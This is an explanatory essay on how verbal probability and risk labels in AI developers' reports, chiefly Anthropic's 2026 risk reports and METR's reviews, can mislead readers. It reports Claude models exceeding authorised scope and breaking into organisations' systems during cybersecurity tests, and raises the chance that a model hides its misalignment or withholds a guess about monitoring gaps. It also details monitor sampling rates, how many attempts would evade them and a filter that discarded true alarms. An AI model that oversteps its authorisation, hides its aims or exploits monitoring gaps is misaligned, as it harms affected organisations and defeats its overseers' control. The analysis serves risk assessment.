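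Translation can also change the strength of a verdict that governments read in several languages. Rakotondravony and colleagues tested 18 probability expressions with 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants coloured in squares on a grid to show the chance of winning a prize, and the expressions did not match one-to-one between languages. When shown a grid with a 40% chance and asked for a suitable phrase, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 expressions and Mandarin speakers only seven. The study's French translation also used "possible" for "likely".

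### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

A developer that puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 10% could write that there is "a small chance" the model has it or that the model is "unlikely" to have it. "A small chance" makes readers think about the model having the capability, while "unlikely" makes them think about the model lacking it. Teigen calls this property directionality.

Researchers can reveal a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence. People usually finish "There is a chance she will win the match, because..." with the player's strengths, and "It is uncertain that she will win, because..." with her opponent's. Phrases such as "a slight possibility" also bring out reasons why the event might happen, even though the probability is low. "A small chance" is less clear-cut than "a chance", since "small" can remind people of reasons why the event might not happen.

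Every ICD 203 and IPCC term for a probability below the middle of the scale emphasizes that the event may not happen. An analyst who sees a 15% chance of an attack has to call it "very unlikely", even if the report is meant to get someone to prepare for it. Kent tried to correct for this by telling readers that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against, and that it was "critically important" to see the same judgement as a one-in-four chance that the event would happen.

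Adding a number doesn't always remove the direction that the wording suggests. When researchers told people that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size, most gave reasons why it would melt. People who read that the chance was "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down, even though a 40% chance fits both descriptions.

A phrase's direction can also hint at how an estimate has changed. Teigen reports that people tend to call an event "probable" if its chance has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. By the same logic, "cannot rule out" may suggest to readers that a developer has become more worried, while "no evidence" draws their attention to the capability's absence. Teigen reports no experiments on either phrase's direction, but lists "it cannot be ruled out" among expressions too indeterminate to be useful.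 Direction can also change what people recommend, even when they understand the probability to be the same.

### "Unlikely" for things that never happen

In most of these experiments, researchers give people a word and ask for a number. Teigen and colleagues have also reversed the task, showing people a range of outcomes and asking which of them a word describes. For example, if forecasters expect the sea to rise by 50 to 90 cm and people are asked how large a rise would be "improbable", they typically choose about 1 m, which is above the expected range.

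The chance of such an outcome is close to zero, but people who translate the same words directly into numbers give perhaps 15–30%. "Possible" has a similar problem. When a test shows that batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people say it is "possible" for a battery to last 3.5 hours, even if only 5–10% do. People still read the terms this way when they have a graph of the probabilities or a numerical definition of the term, so some researchers recommend putting the number before the word.

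Reviewers of Anthropic's CB-2 determination wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 was "unlikely" to cross the threshold. This would mean a 20–45% chance of crossing it on the American scale and a 0–33% chance on the IPCC's. Someone who uses "unlikely" for things outside the expected range would think the reviewers saw almost no chance.

This last reading is less certain for AI verdicts than for sea levels. Teigen's experiments concern quantities with many possible values, whereas a model either crosses a threshold or doesn't. The experiments apply more directly to forecasts of how many people an attack would harm, or how much a model would speed up a weapons project.

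### How severity and expectations change a reading

Readers also interpret a probability word differently depending on the context. Wintle and colleagues note that interpretations are particularly sensitive to how severe or memorable a harm would be, so the same word can mean a different probability for an infection than for death.

Tact is one reason. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may tell the patient it is "possibly" malignant. Teigen reports that patients often recognise such understatement, which gives them good reason to read "possibly" as a higher number when the news is bad. But if the doctor meant the word literally, the patient will be more frightened than necessary.

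Something similar could happen with developers' verdicts. Someone who suspects a company of playing down bad news will read "unlikely" as a higher probability than someone who thinks its lawyers insist on exaggerated caution, though both are reasonably adjusting for the source.

Readers also start with different estimates of how often such events happen in general (the base rate). Heuer describes an ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the embassy. The phrase fits whether the ambassador already thought the chance was one in a hundred or one in four, but the embassy may do little in the first case and quite a bit in the second. When a writer would use the same words for both probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the reader no reason to move from one to the other. The report therefore leaves each reader's estimate unchanged, although each will feel that it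 confirmed what they already thought.

This is a serious weakness for capability verdicts because their readers already disagree so much. A legislator who considers AI-assisted weapons far-fetched and one who expects them soon can both read "unlikely" as confirming their own view. Heuer's example is an illustration, not an experiment, so it does not show how large the effect is.

The period a forecast covers can be just as unclear. Heuer points out that an attack with a 5% chance this month is much more probable over a year. (Heuer adds up the months to get 60%, but the chance of at least one attack in 12 independent months is about 46%.) "Unlikely at this time" could describe both a threat that will soon pass and one that will probably materialise within two years.

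### Whether the writers are right

Readers and writers can agree on what a probability word means and still be wrong about how often the events it describes happen. If everyone takes "likely" to mean 70%, but only 40% of the events that analysts call likely happen, the analysts mislead their readers even though they communicate clearly. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

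To check this, researchers need forecasts with numbers attached. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added them to its reports, writing for example that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, staff at first worried that readers would mistake the figures for scientific calculations, but they got used to the practice. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts with what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and their main fault was that analysts gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified.

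Forensic experts who compare photographs of faces seem to err in the opposite direction. They state their findings on verbal scales, with phrases such as "strong support" for the view that two photographs show the same person. Some scales link each phrase to a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) used examiners' answers in earlier tests to estimate what the ratios should have been.

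The researchers knew which photographs matched, so they could see how often examiners supported the wrong conclusion. One pair in a 2022 European test showed two different people, but 20 of the 60 examiners gave at least weak support to their being the same person, and one gave "extremely strong support". If examiners sometimes say this about different people, their words are weaker evidence even when the match is real.

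Aggadi and colleagues estimated a likelihood ratio of about 50 for the most convincing match in the European tests, but 93% of examiners chose a phrase that officially stood for stronger evidence. Across the matching pairs with a ratio above 1, the median share of examiners who overstated the evidence was 75%.

Errors of this size matter in court. One published forensic scale defines "strong support" as a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. In the earlier example of a town with 10,000 adults, a ratio of 1,000 gives the suspect a 9% chance of being the source, while a ratio of 50 gives a 0.5% chance.

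Aggadi and colleagues pooled many examiners' answers, so their ratios don't describe any particular expert or case. Some of the tests used deliberately difficult pictures, such as masked or ageing faces, and examiners may do better with clear photographs. But the highest ratio from the other tests was 506, still below the range for "strong support" on that scale.

The study shows that an official scale can give experts' words a precise meaning without making their judgements more accurate. If AI developers defined "unlikely" as 5–20%, readers would know what the developers believed, but would still need to check whether those beliefs were accurate. The study was about faces, which are very different from AI models, and it doesn't show that developers overstate or understate their evidence.

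### Applying the scales to AI

Some AI researchers have started to separate the probability of harm from confidence in the assessment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In one example, the overall claim that a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" depends on two narrower claims: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

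The paper argues that readers need to know how confident to be in such claims, and that a number might help. Numbers would also show how doubts add up. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the two narrower claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only 81% confident that both are true. If the developer instead wrote "we are confident" about each claim, readers could easily think it was just as confident in the conclusion.

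The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the most prominent scientific assessment of AI risks, draws on guidance from more than 100 experts. Its executive summary and introduction do not define "likely" or "plausible" numerically or set out a scale of confidence. They use "likely" both for forecasts, such as the automation of many cognitive tasks, and for present facts, such as low rates of AI use in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also call it "plausible" that AI progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. Only one of these can happen, so at least one must have a probability of a third or less.

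In the report's introduction, Bengio and colleagues write that harms such as those from AI-generated media have "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence for some other risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This distinction resembles the IPCC's idea of confidence, but it lacks fixed levels that would let readers compare findings. The report's many contributors could also agree on a phrase while each meaning something slightly different by it, as the members of Kent's board did.

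AI developers' risk reports also leave many of their own terms undefined. The experiments suggest that definitions would help if developers put them right beside the words, but most participants were members of the public with nothing to decide. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) call communicating uncertainty for informed decisions "still an under-researched field". They want future studies to include decision-makers, who may reach different conclusions from the public. For instance, a regulator who reads system cards for a living might well learn a developer's scale.

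The biggest difference between AI verdicts and the Canadian forecasts is that nobody can build a track record for rare catastrophes. Suppose developers release 50 models and estimate that each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are right, and the releases are independent, there is a 61% chance that no catastrophe happens. If the true risk is 3% per model, that chance is still 22%. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk was 1% rather than 3%.

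Safeguards make capability verdicts even harder to check. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, the mistake may never come to light when safeguards stop everyone who tries. Nobody will see an attack if the developer wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, either.

Developers could still build a forecasting record on questions with quicker answers. They could state the probability that a laboratory trial will find a significant effect, or that outside testers will break a safeguard within three months, and then publish the results. If a company's 10% forecasts came true half the time, readers would have good reason to distrust its "very unlikely". A good record would be less conclusive, because a company can be well calibrated about next month's tests and still have no idea how likely a catastrophe is.

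## How "safe", "low risk" and "very low risk" are read

In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", and in August it called the same risk "low". Risk depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a "low" risk could be a remote chance of disaster or a fair chance of minor harm. The two terms, however, look like neighbouring points on a scale of probability alone.

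### What a risk word combines

Mowshowitz summarises the August report's definition of risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that nothing prevents. Expected harm is the average severity of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It depends on exposure (how much people use the model and what they give it access to) and on how much of the harm safeguards stop.

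Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100 million tasks, people give it 10 million tasks a year, and safeguards stop 90% of the harmful actions. About one harmful action per century would get through. If people gave the model ten times as much work, it would be one per decade, although the model had not changed. Safeguards that stopped 99% of harmful actions would bring the rate back to one per century. A developer could call the risk "low" because the model rarely misbehaves, because few people use it, or because the safeguards are good, and any one of these could change without the others.

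Readers of a risk rating can easily miss how severe the harm would be. A 1% chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 deaths both average 0.1 deaths, but a government might prepare very differently for them. Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophic harm both from internal system tampering, for which it raised its assessment, and from biological weapons. SC Media's short news brief *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described the tampering risk as one of the "smaller hazards", in contrast to catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. Someone who read only the brief would think that a minor problem had become slightly more likely.

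### Low compared with what

The August report covers both absolute risk and marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add given that other companies' models already exist. If an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model, the marginal risk could be low even when the absolute risk was high. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about the marginal risk, but someone deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know the absolute risk.

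The rating, which Anthropic published on 14 August, also covers only the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It leaves out the risks of future models. The "low" rating and the figure in CBS News' September story, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, can both be true even though they seem to conflict, because the researcher was talking about AI in general. The wording of the misalignment rating that the press and later system cards repeat doesn't include a period, such as "per year" or "per decade", so readers have to supply their own.

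A "low" risk rating leaves out some people's losses. Claude models had already broken into several organisations' systems during tests, and those organisations had good reason to care. But none of the break-ins was a catastrophe in the report's sense, so they affected the rating only as evidence about what the models might do. Mowshowitz also thought it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of its main threat models.

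### Why the rating changed

Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one set of tests in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs when it published the risk report.

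According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Anthropic also asked Claude to review a draft using internal documents and messages. Claude reported that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

A developer can have good reason to raise a risk rating even when its argument for the rating hasn't changed, because being less sure of the argument can increase expected harm considerably. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. If the developer is 99% sure of the argument, the overall chance is about 1 in 5,000. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 900, more than five times as high. The Next Web wrote that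 the change reflected "uncertainty, not new evidence", which may understate its size. The incidents were also new evidence about how well Anthropic understood its models.

The August report used the same word for two other risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* records that Anthropic's February rating for automated research was also "very low".

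| Risk | February 2026, as published | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low | Low, because of greater uncertainty |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low | Low but not negligible |

In the last row, Anthropic also revised its February verdict. It had discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages with models there over eleven months. Anthropic found no clear misuse, but raised its rating of the February risk to "low". The weapons risk had been higher than Anthropic knew, whereas for misalignment the company had become less sure of its own argument. The three entries for August look almost alike, so someone who read only the ratings would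 probably infer one general trend.

### How large a change it was

Mowshowitz praised the report's definitions of terms such as "misalignment" but did not think there was a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", which left the conclusion "kind of vibey". Without strict definitions, a move from "very low" to "low" could mean a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 50. Nobody outside the company could be much more precise than Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which reported that the risks were still low but not as low as last time.

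A risk can also rise a long way without changing its label. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, but "significant" is undefined too. In 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Someone who tracked only the labels would see no change for months and then a sudden jump in August, even though the risk may have been climbing steadily.

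Mowshowitz thought "very low" would be misleading and was inclined to call the risk "medium". He may disagree with Anthropic about how dangerous its models are, or they may have nearly the same estimate and choose different words for it, as Heuer and his colleague did. Mowshowitz disputed several of Anthropic's arguments, so at least part of the disagreement is about the risk itself, but nobody can tell how much.

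Readers may also assume that a raised risk rating explains other news. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. But the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary that does not represent the organisation's views, gave "increased concerns" about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason for keeping Model 2 private. This is an easy inference to make because Anthropic's report announces both a higher risk and an unreleased model.

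### From eight claims to one word

To rate the risk from misalignment, Anthropic divided it into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across a wide range of situations), and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (appearing only in particular situations). For each kind, Anthropic considered how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm would go unprevented.

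| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Whether Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

The entry for pervasive misalignment, "very unlikely", is stronger than the conclusion of any of the four arguments for it. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on evidence from earlier models and on tests of the current models' behaviour. The other two arguments, which draw on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave and on an analysis of how it trained the current models, each support only "somewhat unlikely".

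Weaker arguments can add up to a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose two arguments each show that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", and two others each show that it is "somewhat unlikely". Starting from an even chance, either of the first two alone would lower the probability to 25%, and either of the others alone would lower it to 40%. These correspond to odds of 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. Under Bayes' rule the odds multiply, so all four arguments together would lower the probability to about 5%, which anyone might call "very unlikely". But if all four would fail for the same reason, the extra arguments add little, and the probability might stay near 25%.

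They share a weakness, because most of them rely on the claim that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its misalignment from the behaviour tests might well have hidden it in earlier versions too.

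The parts above cover accidental misalignment, and Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the overall risk could not be "very low" whatever the incidents had shown. Anthropic could reply that "low" in that claim only means "not high", which includes "very low". Without definitions, readers can't tell whether Anthropic contradicted itself or used the word loosely.

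### An argument with four links

The claim that Anthropic would "likely" prevent a catastrophe relies partly on an argument about models used inside the company. A model that tried to cause serious harm would likely have to try many times. Some of those attempts would likely happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would likely detect at least one, and staff would then likely stop the harm.

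Each step sounds reassuring, but the argument holds only if all four are true. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. If each step has a 66% probability, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 19%.

| Probability of each link | Probability that all four hold |
|---|---|
| 66% | 19% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
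| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

These figures are only illustrative, because they use the IPCC's meaning of "likely" and Anthropic may have meant something much stronger. For the conclusion to be "likely" in the IPCC's sense, each of the four steps would need a probability of just over 90%, which the IPCC would call "very likely". A reader who sees "likely" in every step and in the conclusion has no reason to notice that it must mean a higher probability in the steps than in the conclusion.

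A broken link also doesn't always lead to catastrophe. A model might try only once and still get caught, or might be too clumsy to succeed. And the chain matters only if a model tries to cause serious harm. If the chance of that were 1%, and nothing but this chain could prevent the harm, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.34% if the chain had a 66% chance of holding and 0.81% if it had a 19% chance. The second figure is more than twice the first, but someone might reasonably call either one "low".

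How strong the middle links are depends on where the attempts happen, because repeated attempts are much more likely to be sampled in some places than in others. According to Anthropic's monitoring rates, as quoted by Mowshowitz, one monitor checks a 25% sample of potentially impactful steps that models take in the most common coding tools. If a model made ten harmful attempts there, the chance that at least one fell in the sample would be 94%. For some other internal traffic the sampling rate is only 0.2%, so the chance with ten attempts would be 2%, and it would take about 1,000 attempts to raise it to 86%.

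Even a sampled attempt can go undetected. A second stage of the monitoring filters out false alarms so that staff have a manageable number of cases to read. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the correct alarms.

The calculation for ten attempts assumes that the model has no information about where monitoring is weak. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. It asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, and neither identified them. This is mildly reassuring, although a model could withhold a correct guess in order to exploit the gap.

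Mowshowitz had a more practical doubt, because Anthropic had failed to notice three break-ins during its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. That failure makes "likely" difficult to accept without a number or a test result beside it, though it doesn't refute the third link, because the company has since looked much harder.

### What people mean by "safe"

"Safe" causes a more basic misunderstanding than "low". At a workshop on biotechnology, specialists used "safe" to mean that a risk was acceptable, while citizens used it to mean that there was no danger. Both meanings are common in ordinary speech. People call a bridge safe although bridges occasionally collapse, but someone who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat is asking whether there is any danger.

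Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as "made safe for general use". A specialist would take this to mean that safeguards had reduced the danger enough to justify the model's release, while a citizen could take it to mean that the danger was gone. If the model later helped someone commit a crime, only the citizen would think the statement had been false. A single workshop doesn't show how many people hold each view, and its participants weren't discussing AI.

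The specialists' meaning also includes a value judgement. If 100 million people each face a one-in-10-million risk of serious harm, about ten of them will be harmed. Two people can agree on that number and still disagree about whether the product is safe, because only one of them thinks its benefits justify the harm. A developer that writes "safe" makes this judgement for its readers, when "low risk" would leave some of it to them.

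People also confuse hazard with risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will, given how people are exposed to it. Bleach is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and in a drinking glass, but the risk is much lower in the cupboard. The World Health Organization's cancer agency places processed meat in the same category as tobacco smoke. The category describes how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, but smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon.

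Freudenstein and colleagues found that readers mistake statements about hazards for statements about risk. A capability verdict is much like a hazard statement, so legislators could misread OpenAI's "Critical" the same way and want to ban a model whose safeguards work well.

The opposite mistake is to read "low risk" as "low capability". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to extensive non-public information, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research, which a reader who saw only "low" would not learn. Both findings can be true because the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while the danger Anthropic fears most is an acceleration of a thousandfold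 or more within a year.

### The case for words without numbers

"Very low", "low" and "medium" are ordinal words, which rank risks without showing how far apart they are. Ordinal scales can work well when people know the levels. European avalanche forecasters use five: "low", "moderate", "considerable", "high" and "very high". Each level has a published description of how stable the snow is and how easily an avalanche could start, so a skier who doesn't know what "considerable" means can look it up and learn that it is only the middle level. But the danger rises much faster than the level numbers, which go from one to five, and the words don't make this clear.

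Avalanche forecasters can also learn from many winters of accidents, while AI developers have no such record. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If so, a figure such as 0.3% would be mostly invented. Readers might also mistake it for a calculated result, as the Canadian intelligence staff had feared, and newspapers would repeat it without the assumptions behind it.

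Ordinal words can also be easier to agree on than probabilities. Anthropic's senior staff disagreed about the August rating and probably could not have agreed on a probability, but they agreed to raise it one level and did so within weeks of the incidents. If the company had insisted on a defensible number first, it might have left "very low" in place for months.

But a developer that can't defend a precise number can often give a rough range, as Anthropic did elsewhere in the same report. According to Mowshowitz, its estimates for a catastrophe caused by a new kind of biological or chemical weapon were a 1–10% chance that a particular well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes.

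Multiplied together, these come to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times as high, which would fit a world with about ten such groups. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, but the range still excludes both "practically impossible" and "probably within ten years".

Even a catastrophe that Anthropic calls "highly unlikely" could justify very large spending on prevention. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 would mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. The top of its range is about 0.2% a year, a fifth of that 1%, so an event ten times as damaging would have twice the expected loss. These figures describe the chance of the catastrophe itself,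 not how much Anthropic's models add to it, which is a separate and probably harder estimate.

Because Anthropic published its numbers, an outsider could dispute them. Mowshowitz thought the estimated chance of someone using a finished weapon was far too low given the history of laboratory accidents, and that large nations would attempt such a project more often than Anthropic assumed if they expected to succeed. Another reader could substitute different figures and see how much the result changed. No one can do that with the misalignment rating, because it is given only as the word "low" and a reader who disagrees can only propose a different word.

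A defender of ordinal words could argue that risk is harder to estimate for misalignment than for weapons. Governments and terrorists have a record of trying to make weapons, while no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe through misalignment. An honest range for misalignment might be so wide that critics would mock it, but it would at least show readers how little the developer knows. Readers can't tell from the word "low" whether the range behind it is narrow or wide.

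A developer needs to know even less to make a comparison than to give a range. It may have no idea whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million and still have good reason to think the risk has increased. Anthropic made such a comparison for Mythos Preview when it added "higher than for previous models" to its "very low" rating, so readers learned of an increase that the rating alone would not have shown.

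## What is lost between the test result and the reader

Few people who act on a verdict read the test results behind it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, is over 200 pages long. Most people rely instead on an executive summary, a news story, or a briefing based on the news story. Each is usually shorter than the one before, so each writer has to choose which qualifications to drop.

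Information can be lost within the developer's own document. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examined how OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of its 2024 model GPT-4o. OpenAI tested text and voice separately. It rated voice low risk, and text only "marginally" crossed from low to medium. The scorecard label was "Medium". Someone who saw only the label would not know that one result was low and the other barely medium. Samadi accepts that public documents have to compress, but argues that readers should be able to reconstruct how a result became a label. Readers of this scorecard could, because OpenAI put "marginally" in the sentence right under the label, but the label is easier to repeat than that sentence.

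### A survey of sixteen staff

A survey at Anthropic shows the same process over more steps. One of the thresholds the company tested Opus 4.6 against was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Its automated tests could no longer rule this out. The model scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks where any score above 0.6 required closer scrutiny. With an experimental scaffold, it also made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that even a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Anthropic therefore based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

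The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic asked the five who hadn't answered "unlikely" to clarify their views, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

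All of this is in the system card's section on the survey. Much less of it is in the places where people are more likely to look:

| Place | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| System card, survey section | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible, then the follow-up |
| System card, summary of the autonomy tests | "0 of 16" believed the model could become a replacement within three months |
| System card, opening conclusions | "None of the 16" believed it could fully automate entry-level roles |
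| February risk report, table of evidence | "None of the participants" believed it met the threshold |
| February risk report, executive summary | The model is "far from" fully automating research, and the risk is "very low" |

The five dissenting answers disappeared at the first step, within a single chapter. In the opening conclusions, Anthropic partly restored them by adding that some respondents felt the model could already do the job "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". The risk report's table of evidence omits the five answers, and its executive summary doesn't mention the survey.

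The executive summary is also more confident than the body of the risk report. The summary uses "far from", which rules out a model that is fairly close to fully automating research in key fields. In the body, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" that point. The body does use "far from" about automating all of Anthropic's AI research, but that is a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. On the lower bar, the system card had put the model in a "gray zone" where "the margin to the threshold is unclear". Both descriptions can be true, but the executive summary includes only the reassuring one.

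In the executive summary's table, Anthropic rated four risks, including novel chemical and biological weapons, which it rated "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Below the table, it wrote that "risks are low for each" of the four, without mentioning the uncertainty.

### What METR found

For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, the evaluator METR saw the survey questions and corresponded with Anthropic about the answers.

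The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had ticked it straight away, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, that is a reason to discard the answer rather than count it as a "no". METR considered "None of the participants believed" inaccurate and proposed saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

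The two descriptions could lead to very different decisions. "None of the participants believed" suggests 16 people who were sure the model fell short. The more accurate version would also fit 15 people who each saw a 40% chance that the model would reach that level within three months, a possibility a company would want to prepare for.

The follow-up may have biased the result. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested higher risk, so any misreading of the question by the other eleven would have gone unnoticed. METR also thought staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

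The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. Staff read in the introduction that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR treated the follow-up, the introduction and the small sample as minor issues, but the small sample does limit the conclusion. Even if nobody in a random sample of 16 thinks a model has met a threshold, up to about 17% of all staff could still think so, at the usual 95% confidence level.

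METR had two larger doubts about the survey. Its earlier trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately in a survey. It also pointed out that AI could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if humans still chose the direction of research, and no answers to the survey could rule that out.

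METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by stating clearly that one respondent had never directly answered and by restoring the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, and omitting the word made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR wrote a second version of its review that assumed Anthropic would make both corrections and dropped those two objections. It kept its objections to the 50% cut-off and to the overall argument.

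Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. When it published both versions in May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. But by then it had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. The lack of such reports is fairly strong evidence, because a large number of people were using the model and anyone who had automated a whole field would have had good reason to announce it.

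Most of that reassurance was not available in February. Anyone who had to act on the verdict then relied on a conclusion that was probably right and an argument too weak to establish it. It is hard to convey both in a one-line summary of METR's review. "Outside reviewer agrees risk is very low" suggests that the reviewer found the survey adequate, and "outside reviewer finds evidence inadequate" suggests that the model may be dangerous. A short summary would probably also omit that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

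### What outside accounts kept

People who wrote about the Opus 4.6 system card selected different details from the same few paragraphs. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, reported that none of the 16 staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. This repeats Anthropic's summary rather than the original answers. SmarterX also left out that staff were supposed to account for better scaffolding and tools, which makes the finding sound weaker than it does in Anthropic's version. But SmarterX did report that the decision "came down to an internal survey of 16 Anthropic employees", a limitation that the risk report's executive summary omits.

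The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter issue about the model, quoted Anthropic's statement that most of its automated tests could no longer help rule out the threshold. The quotation then skipped two sentences, marked by an ellipsis, and continued with the staff's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700%. One of the omitted sentences contained the "0 of 16" verdict, so the quotation gives the reasons for worry without Anthropic's conclusion. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, kept both the "gray zone" and the reliance on a small survey, so its readers learned more about the uncertainty than readers of the risk report's summary did.

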